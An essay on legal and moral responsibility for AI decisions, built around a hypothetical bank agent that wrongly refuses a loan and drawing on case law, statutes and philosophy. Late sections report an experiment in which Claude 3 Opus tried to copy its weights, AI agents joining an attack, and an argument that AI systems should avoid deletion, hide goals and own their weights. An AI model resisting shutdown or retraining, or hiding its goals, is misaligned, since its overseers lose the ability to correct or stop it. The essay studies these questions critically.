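Public officials can only make decisions that the law empowers them to make, so it can matter whether anyone made a decision. In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter agreeing to accept about A$839,000, described as including interest, if he paid by the end of January. An official had entered some details into a computer template, and the system had generated the text. Pintarich paid, and the office later demanded more interest.

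In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (May 2018), two of the three judges of the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but no official had concluded that Pintarich need not pay the rest, so the office had not made a decision that could bind it.

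Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology because automated systems now produce outcomes that no official has thought about. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if an authority could issue what looked like a valid decision and then disown it because of what an official had or hadn't thought. The High Court declined to hear an appeal, so the majority's ruling stands.

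Kerr and the majority disagreed about whether the law should require a mind, though neither claimed that the computer had one. Kerr's approach seems better for people in Pintarich's position, who have no way of knowing what the sender of a letter was thinking. If Dana had applied to a public lender under the majority's rule, the lender might have argued that nobody had refused her.

A legislature can avoid this difficulty by declaring that an official made the decision. Australia's Migration Act allows the responsible minister to arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats those decisions as the minister's own, even though the minister may know nothing about the applicant. The rule is defensible because applicants know whose decision to challenge, even though it is obviously false as a description of anyone's thinking.

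In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented software called Diella as minister for public procurement. But the presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister", and the software received no office or authority of its own. It could still have power over bidders, by Lazar's test, if it ranked the bids for public contracts and officials signed whatever it recommended.

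### When a score is a decision

The closest case to Dana's began in Germany. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a private agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, treated the weights as a trade secret, and argued that it merely supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

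The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA makes such a decision when it calculates a person's credit score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and the lender could say that it didn't know how the score worked.

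The Court decided this by judging how much the score affected what happened next, and it didn't need a theory of mind to do so. A bank probably could not avoid the rule by having a manager approve 600 of its agent's refusals a day. Where the law permits such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

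In February 2025 the same Court ruled on what explanation a customer was owed after a mobile phone company in Austria refused her a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be. That is similar to telling Dana whether the agent would have approved her if her income had been steady, and such an explanation could be accurate whether or not the agent has reasons.

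Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, doubt that explanations of this sort do what the law wants from reasons. They identify four purposes of giving reasons:

- It makes for better decisions, because a person who must justify a decision takes more care over it.
- It protects due process by helping people to challenge decisions.
- It respects the human agency of the person who decides and of the person affected.
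- It strengthens the decision-maker's authority by making decisions easier to accept.

They argue that machine explanations largely fail at the first three, because these work by influencing a human decision-maker, but are very good at the fourth. An explanation that makes people accept a decision without improving it may do them more harm than good.

This is a serious worry about Dana's letter, which might persuade her to give up even if it is wrong. But the argument understates how much a duty to explain can affect an organisation, and the case for a legal right to reasons doesn't depend on whether the machine has any. A bank that has to defend thousands of refusals has a reason to test its agent before sending them, even though the software doesn't care about its own reputation. And if the bank accurately told Dana that steady deposits would have changed the result, that would help her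 challenge the refusal, for example by showing that the agent misread her bank statements.

### Laws about autonomy and personhood

Since January 2026, a California statute known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute doesn't deny that a system can act autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to someone else's fault. If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI under this law, OpenAI could not have defended itself by saying that its agents acted on their own. It could have argued that nobody could have foreseen the attack, but the earlier alerts would have made that hard.

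Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name, such as by owning property or being a party to a lawsuit. Idaho's 2022 law lists AI with animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment, and Utah's 2024 law includes plants, bodies of water and the weather. Being on these lists implies nothing about what a thing can do, since they cover chimpanzees, which pursue goals and feel pain, as well as the weather, which does neither. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient", as well as barring them from marrying, owning property or managing companies. A legislature can impose those bans, but its declaration would not determine whether AI systems are sentient.

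The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable for harm caused by a defect even if they were not careless. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. So a manufacturer cannot disclaim responsibility for learned behaviour merely because no engineer chose it. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data but not purely financial loss, so it would not help Dana recover the income she lost because she had no van.

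The EU's AI Act likewise assigns duties to people and organisations, mainly the "provider", who develops a system, and the "deployer", who uses it. Osmond and Jego (2026) surveyed eleven legal and policy frameworks in *Mind the Gap* and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. They argue that the division between provider and deployer breaks down when a company takes another company's model, runs it in a loop and connects it to a live database, because this changes what the system can do. They overstate the problem, since the Act already treats someone who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider. But they are right that a model's sophistication is a poor guide to who should answer for it. The model that refused Dana, for example, could do nothing to her until the bank gave it access to the bank's records and post.

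### Legal status without a mind

These rulings and statutes are weak evidence that AI systems lack agency, because the law also withholds legal capacities from people who act for reasons. A ten-year-old can't make most binding contracts. For centuries, a married woman in England couldn't make most contracts in her own name, even though marriage didn't affect her ability to act for reasons. That rule was largely about who controlled property.

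Courts can assume that a machine did something without giving it the status a person would have. Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The UK Supreme Court assumed for the purposes of the case that DABUS had created the inventions by itself, but ruled against Thaler in December 2023 because the Patents Act requires an inventor to be a natural person. The court was interpreting a statute and did not need to decide what DABUS could do.

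Judges and legislators mostly want to know who can pay compensation, who could have prevented the harm and who will be more careful next time. The bank can pay Dana, but its agent has no money and would not mind losing any. That is a good reason to hold the bank responsible for the refusal, even if the agent understood her file better than any loan officer.

Corporations show, conversely, that something can have legal status without a mind of its own. In 1892 Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a new company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. His wife and five of his children held one each. When the company failed, its creditors wanted him to pay its debts. The House of Lords ruled in 1896 that the company was a separate person in law and that its debts were not his. The company had no obvious mind other than Salomon's, though some philosophers think that large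 corporations are agents in their own right.

New Zealand went further in 2017, when its parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person with human representatives to act for it. Nobody had to show that the river had beliefs. A parliament could do something similar for AI systems, as some writers propose, but this would not make the systems any more capable of acting for reasons.

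## What each view implies for responsibility and oversight

Suppose Dana's agent misread her bank statements. Her income is steady, and a careful loan officer would have approved her. By the time anyone notices, she has lost a big job because she had no van. She might want compensation, an explanation, an apology, or simply someone to be angry with, and she may be owed only some of these.

### The responsibility gap

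The thought that nobody may be to blame for what a machine does comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument has four steps:

1. We can justly hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives on that basis.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for it when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers for it when it doesn't.
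3. A learning machine changes the rules it acts by while it is in use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. So learning machines do some things for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. You are responsible if you burn your house down while using it properly, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. For the third step, he imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. The lift had adjusted its own settings since the manufacturer installed it. It also isn't faulty in the ordinary sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

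Dana's agent doesn't quite fit this description, since its weights stay fixed once training ends. The bank could have run it on thousands of old applications before it sent any letters, and learned roughly how often it misreads bank statements. The bank still couldn't have known that it would misread Dana's. So the third step is true of her refusal but much less true of the rate of bad refusals. Matthias allows in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a different point, but in Dana's case it is arguably the main one.

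In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues for a responsibility gap in a more extreme case, in which an autonomous aircraft knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft does this for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

1. It is permissible to use a weapon only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
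2. If an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. This excludes both the people who programmed the aircraft and the officer who sent it.
3. The aircraft isn't responsible either, because it is not a fitting object of blame or punishment.
4. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. He thinks we treat people like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for the decision to kill them. The second premise is too strong as stated, because someone who hires an assassin is responsible for the murder even though the assassin acts autonomously. The premise is more plausible when the agent does something that nobody asked for or expected.

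A refused loan is less serious than a death, and we accept many commercial losses that are nobody's fault. But *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for wanting someone to be responsible in cases more like Dana's. Its example is April, a Black woman whom an automated hiring system rejects because of her race and gender. One reason is that people take more care over a decision if they will be blamed for it. The other is that April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, seems entitled to resent someone, since many people helped to set up the system that harmed her. These are good reasons to make someone responsible, but they don't show that anyone already is.

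### Answering for one's tools

Some writers deny that there is a gap. Sparrow and Flenady quote Joanna Bryson, who wrote in 2010 that damage caused by a tool is ordinarily the operator's fault, or the manufacturer's if the tool is badly made, and that robots are no different. Véliz says much the same about algorithms.

This reply doesn't require the bank to have foreseen Dana's refusal. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't defend herself by saying she didn't know which child it would bite. Similarly, the bank chose to let a system it couldn't fully predict decide who gets a loan, and it is responsible for that choice.

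Baum and colleagues doubt that responsibility for the choice always extends to the result, for three reasons. So many people contribute to a system that it may be impossible to say which of them is at fault. Some biases are hard to test for because developers often lack the relevant data, such as applicants' sexual orientation. And a system might be the best that anyone could build, and fairer than any human, but still treat a few people badly, in which case nobody did anything wrong by using it.

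The third difficulty is the most serious. If the bank chose the best model, tested it properly and kept checking it, it is hard to see whom Dana could fairly blame. The same can happen when a person makes the decision. A conscientious officer who misreads a smudged statement has done little to deserve blame, and we don't usually think the lack of someone to blame is a moral problem. We expect the officer to apologise and the bank to put things right.

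So there may be a gap, but it is narrower than Matthias thought, concerning blame for the occasional errors of a system that people chose and supervised carefully. The law can still make the bank pay compensation without proof of fault, as Baum and colleagues accept. The bank can also find out what went wrong and tell Dana, even if nobody was to blame.

One proposal would fill even this gap. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for a machine's actions in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. At Dana's bank, a director might sign for every refusal the agent makes. Blaming her for something she couldn't foresee would normally be unfair, but less so if she had agreed to take the blame. The arrangement would improve the bank's behaviour only if she stood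 to lose something by signing, such as her bonus, and could take the agent out of service when she no longer wanted to sign.

### Dana's refusal under the four answers

None of the four answers about reasons and power relieves the bank of responsibility. An agent can act for reasons without being morally responsible, as a four-year-old does, and an agent with power over Dana still has no money to compensate her. The answers differ more in what they require of an overseer and in the damage that results if people rely on the wrong one.

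| Answer | Who answers for the wrongful refusal | What an overseer must be able to do | What goes wrong if the answer is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reasons nor power | The bank, or the developer if the model was defective | Check the agent's outputs well enough to stand behind them | Nobody looks for goals or decisions that the bank didn't choose |
| Reasons without power | The bank, and any officer who approved the refusal knowing its grounds | Learn the agent's reasons and overrule the bad ones | Officers trust reasons that played no part in the decision, or review cases that they can't really change |
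| Power without reasons | The bank and the developer, for giving the agent power and failing to limit it | Restrict the agent, stop it and reverse what it did | The bank blames "the system" for decisions that it controlled, or misses a strategy behind the errors |
| Reasons and power | The bank, though the agent may have duties too | All of the above, and check whether the agent behaves differently when nobody is watching | People give legal protection to a tool, and its owner hides behind it |

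### If the agent is only an instrument

If the agent is an instrument, its letter is like a meter reading, and someone has to vouch for it. Sparrow and Flenady don't think that person must understand the machine completely. It may be enough that she has watched it work reliably over time and that her peers trust her judgement. But if someone challenges the output, she can't meet her duty by replying that it came from the machine, because that might excuse her but doesn't justify the claim.

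Vouching for an agent's reliability is different from vouching for its decision about Dana. If 98 per cent of the agent's decisions are sound, someone at the bank could truthfully vouch for its reliability, but 200 of every 10,000 decisions would still be bad. To be of any use to Dana, that person must also commit to reopening her case if she gives grounds for doubting the decision.

Sparrow and Flenady also warn that an organisation may hold someone responsible for outputs that she never agreed to vouch for and could not check. If the bank prints a junior clerk's name at the bottom of every letter, it has someone to blame, but it has treated the clerk unfairly and done nothing for Dana. They add that reliability isn't the only thing that needs defending. If a police force relies on software to decide whom to arrest in a neighbourhood it has long over-policed, an expert's assurance that the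 software works does not settle whether the police should use it.

The instrument view also has a legal problem. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and if the agent intends nothing and nobody at the bank knew about Dana, the bank might escape rules that would have applied to a human officer. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, proposes objective standards to avoid this. A court would ask whether the conduct met a standard of reasonable care, or would presume that whoever is behind the system intended its foreseeable consequences. The people who design and use AI programs remain responsible.

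In Dana's case, this means comparing the refusal with what a competent loan officer would have done. Such an officer wouldn't have misread the statements, so the refusal fell short of that standard. This resembles the test that Mance proposed in *Quoine*, and courts already judge much human carelessness in the same way. The approach would also still work if AI systems turned out to have intentions. It is less satisfying for wrongs such as fraud, where we object partly to the deceiver's state of mind.

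### If the agent acts for reasons

Baum and colleagues argue that having a bank officer approve each refusal makes her responsible only if she is in a position to know what she is doing. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, a manager who accepts a biased system's advice may know that he is rejecting an applicant without being able to know that he is discriminating against her.

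The problem is worst when the officer and the system disagree. Suppose the officer would approve Dana, but the system recommends refusal with no explanation. The system may have made an error, or it may have found a pattern that she missed. She can't tell which, so Baum and colleagues think either decision would be arbitrary. They conclude that unexplained recommendations are useless when the officer and the system agree and undermine the officer's responsibility when they disagree.

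This dilemma is overstated. Suppose that approval and refusal are equally likely to be correct, that the officer is right 80 per cent of the time and the agent 90 per cent, and that their errors are independent. When they agree, they are right in 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.02), or about 97 per cent, of cases, so the officer learns something from the agreement. When they disagree, the agent is right in 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 per cent, of cases, so it wouldn't be arbitrary to follow the agent. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can help, but say that it is often hard to establish. That is a problem for a lender, which never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

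Their remedy is to show the officer the system's reasons, so that she can find out where the two disagree. They may disagree about a fact, such as whether Dana's deposits vary. Or they may start from the same facts but differ on what those facts count for or against. Baum and colleagues imagine a system with information that an applicant got into Yale through a bribe. The system and the manager both treat the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree. But the system also counts it against the applicant's character, while the manager welcomes it as a sign of a rich and well-connected family.

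An explanation of what would have changed the result isn't always enough to tell such roles apart. The officer may learn that the agent would have approved Dana if her income had been steady, but still not know whether the agent counted the variation against Dana or only gave her average income less weight because of it. The difference may not matter to Dana, who just needs to prove that her income is steady, but it matters to an officer who has to decide whether the agent weighed the facts sensibly.

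Baum and colleagues use "reasons" to mean information that plays a certain role in producing the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. Someone who thinks the agent is only an instrument can therefore accept most of their proposal. Getting the explanations right is difficult, because they must cite information that actually contributed to the output, and Baum and colleagues admit that a neural network's processes may be inaccessible or too complicated for people to grasp. They suggest, among other things, building a simpler stand-in, much as the explanation method LIME does, and reporting the stand-in's reasons instead.

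Graff's warning that talk of reasons gives users false expectations applies to reasons taken from a stand-in and to those a language model writes itself. An officer who reads "Dana's deposits vary too much" may trust it as she would a colleague's remark. The bank could reduce the risk by showing officers only reasons that have passed a test. For example, if evening out the deposits in a copy of Dana's file doesn't change the result, the explanation should not mention them.

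The alternative is to approve refusals without knowing the grounds for them. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) argues that people who do this no longer exercise their own agency and act "as instruments of the AI-system". The paper gives the example of a loan applicant, who can demand fair treatment from a bank employee because she would owe the employee the same if their roles were reversed. This relationship requires two people who can share reasons, and an employee who can only cite the AI's decision has no reasons to share.

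Brand and Nannini go too far if they mean that relying on an unexplained judgement always makes someone an instrument. A patient who takes a pill because she trusts her doctor has a good reason to take it, even if she knows no pharmacology. But their description fits the manager who has 48 seconds for each refusal. The bank could test how well it fits by slipping refusals it knows are wrong into her queue. If she approves these as often as the others, her review doesn't affect who gets a loan and only provides someone to blame.

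### If the agent has power of its own

If the agent makes more decisions than anyone can check, explanations are not enough, and the bank also has to limit what the agent can do before someone notices a mistake. Suppose a faulty update makes 5 per cent of its refusals wrong. If it sends 2,000 refusals a night, it will have wrongly refused 100 people by morning. If it may send only 200 before a person looks at a sample, the number falls to 10. The bank could also let the agent approve loans by itself but pass every refusal to an officer, which would protect applicants at some risk to the bank.

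Being able to stop the agent is of little use if nobody else can process applications, so the bank has to keep some loan officers. Schmitz and Bryson give another reason to keep them. In a public office, people with different moral outlooks correct one another, and some will question an instruction or report wrongdoing. If one model replaces these people, the organisation loses their differences. An applicant whom one officer treats harshly may do better with the next, but a model that misreads Dana's statements will probably misread them again when she reapplies.

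Schmitz and Bryson think that when AI makes responsibility disappear, this results from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution, and is not inevitable. They propose three rules for public bodies, which would suit Dana's bank almost as well: keep lines of human accountability clear and fair, ensure that the people who work with a system can check that it is working correctly, and introduce AI only where it doesn't reduce the institution's capacity to do its job legitimately and provide long-term stability.

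Others would put duties on the system itself. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them not to. The law could treat such agents as having duties without treating them as persons or giving them rights. If Dana's bank told such an agent to refuse foreigners and the law forbade this, the agent would decline. In the experiments on delegation, many models did not refuse when people asked them to cheat.

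A duty on a machine can't work the same way as a duty on a person. Schmitz and Bryson observe that holding people accountable depends on their responding to penalties, for instance because they value their time and careers. The loan agent has no career, so in practice the duty would have to work through training and testing, with penalties for the people who release an agent that breaks the law. Matthias's *From coder to creator* (2009) proposes criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility for machines. These criteria are meant to avoid the question of whether a machine has a mind, but a legal status would not give the loan agent anything to lose.

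Law-following also has a drawback, because laws are often vague and an agent that has to interpret them gains some power over the bank. If it wrongly concluded that lending to freelancers was illegal, it would both refuse Dana and disobey the bank. The duty is easiest to defend where the law is clear. In doubtful cases, the agent could be required to ask a person, who can be held responsible for the interpretation.

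### Rights and contracts

A more radical view is that control will fail with very capable agents and that people should bargain with them instead. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving some AI systems basic rights to hold property, make contracts and sue. Their argument is about human safety more than AI welfare. If people and AI systems can trade repeatedly, both have something to lose from a conflict, whereas a system that cannot own property or rely on promises has less reason to avoid one.

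*Against Coercion* defends what Sekatskaya calls a Synthetic Social Contract:

1. A system with long-term goals has an incentive to avoid deletion and retraining, since either could prevent it from achieving them.
2. If developers threaten to delete or retrain it whenever its goals differ from theirs, it has an incentive to hide its goals.
3. People can't keep control indefinitely over systems that are faster and more intelligent than they are.
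4. So a stable peace requires removing the threat, by making deletion a crime and giving such systems ownership of their weights and of the computers they need to exist.
5. A system that is secure in this way would gain less from seizing power than from cooperating.

To support the second step, she cites an experiment in which researchers told Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, about training that would conflict with its values. In one setting, given the opportunity, it tried to copy its weights elsewhere 35 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent when it had no information about such training. This is evidence that a threat to a model's values can change its behaviour, but not that the model would have kept a bargain.

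One objection is that these rights would weaken human control while people still have it. Sekatskaya would protect digital agents from being altered, interrupted or replaced without their consent. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped all work with the main model involved; under her contract, a company might have to negotiate before doing this. People may lose little by giving up control if it is going to fail anyway, but if it could have succeeded, the contract might cause the loss of control that it is meant to make safe.

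Enforcement is also a problem. If people are too weak to control such systems, they are probably too weak to punish them for breaking a contract. Sekatskaya answers that there will be many such systems, and that each will want the others' help in suppressing any that tries to take over. Perhaps they will help one another do this, but they might also cooperate against people. The agents in the Hugging Face attack mostly joined in instead of restraining one another. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, though, so this is weak evidence about what rival systems would do.

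Sekatskaya would extend rights to AI systems gradually, as both sides show that they can be trusted. But she argues that a system under threat can pretend to comply and that people can't reliably detect this. If so, early good behaviour would be poor evidence of trustworthiness, and granting even the first rights would be risky. A supporter could reply that continued control is risky too. That is true for systems more capable than people, but it gives little reason to grant the loan agent rights, since Sekatskaya doesn't count present systems as full agents.

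Another, more ordinary danger of giving AI systems property rights is that companies could use them to avoid liability. Suppose the agent owned £500 and were legally liable for its own decisions. The bank could tell Dana to sue the agent, which could pay her at most £500. Any such scheme would therefore have to keep the bank liable, at least for whatever the agent couldn't pay.

### What every view supports

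Someone who thinks that the agent is a calculator and someone who thinks that it is a colleague can agree on a good deal of what the bank should do now:

- **Name who answers.** Before the agent sends a letter, the bank should name a person who can reverse its decisions, pay compensation and take it out of service. On the instrument view, this person vouches for the outputs. On the other views, her role prevents the agent's reasons or power from becoming the bank's excuse.
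- **Keep records that allow a rerun.** The bank needs Dana's file as the agent received it, the instructions, the version of the model and the sampling settings. Without these, it can't tell a misread statement from an unlucky draw.
- **Vary the facts.** Rerunning altered copies of real files can expose a faulty instrument, a false explanation or a goal that nobody intended.
- **Let people reply.** Dana should be able to send in her bank statements and have someone with enough time and authority look at them. She may be the only person who knows that her income is steady.
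- **Limit and stop.** The bank should cap the number of decisions that nobody has checked, and keep enough staff to carry on without the agent.

These measures reduce the savings the bank bought the agent to achieve. Sparrow expects that the pressures that lead armies to develop autonomous weapons will also lead them to remove human approval, and banks face a similar temptation. Not every decision deserves the same effort. Baum and colleagues would accept a responsibility gap for film recommendations, where little is at stake, and perhaps for some self-driving cars, where there may be no time to hand control to a person. Dana's loan differs on both counts because she could lose her livelihood and can wait until morning for an answer.

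The last measure is the one supporters of AI rights are most likely to dispute, at least for future agents. Shutting an agent down and keeping a copy of its weights would remove part of the conflict, because it would stop the agent without destroying it. That wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that interrupting a digital agent also requires its consent. But it would let the bank act at once and consider later whether it had wronged the agent. If the bank couldn't stop the agent, it would go on wronging applicants in the meantime.
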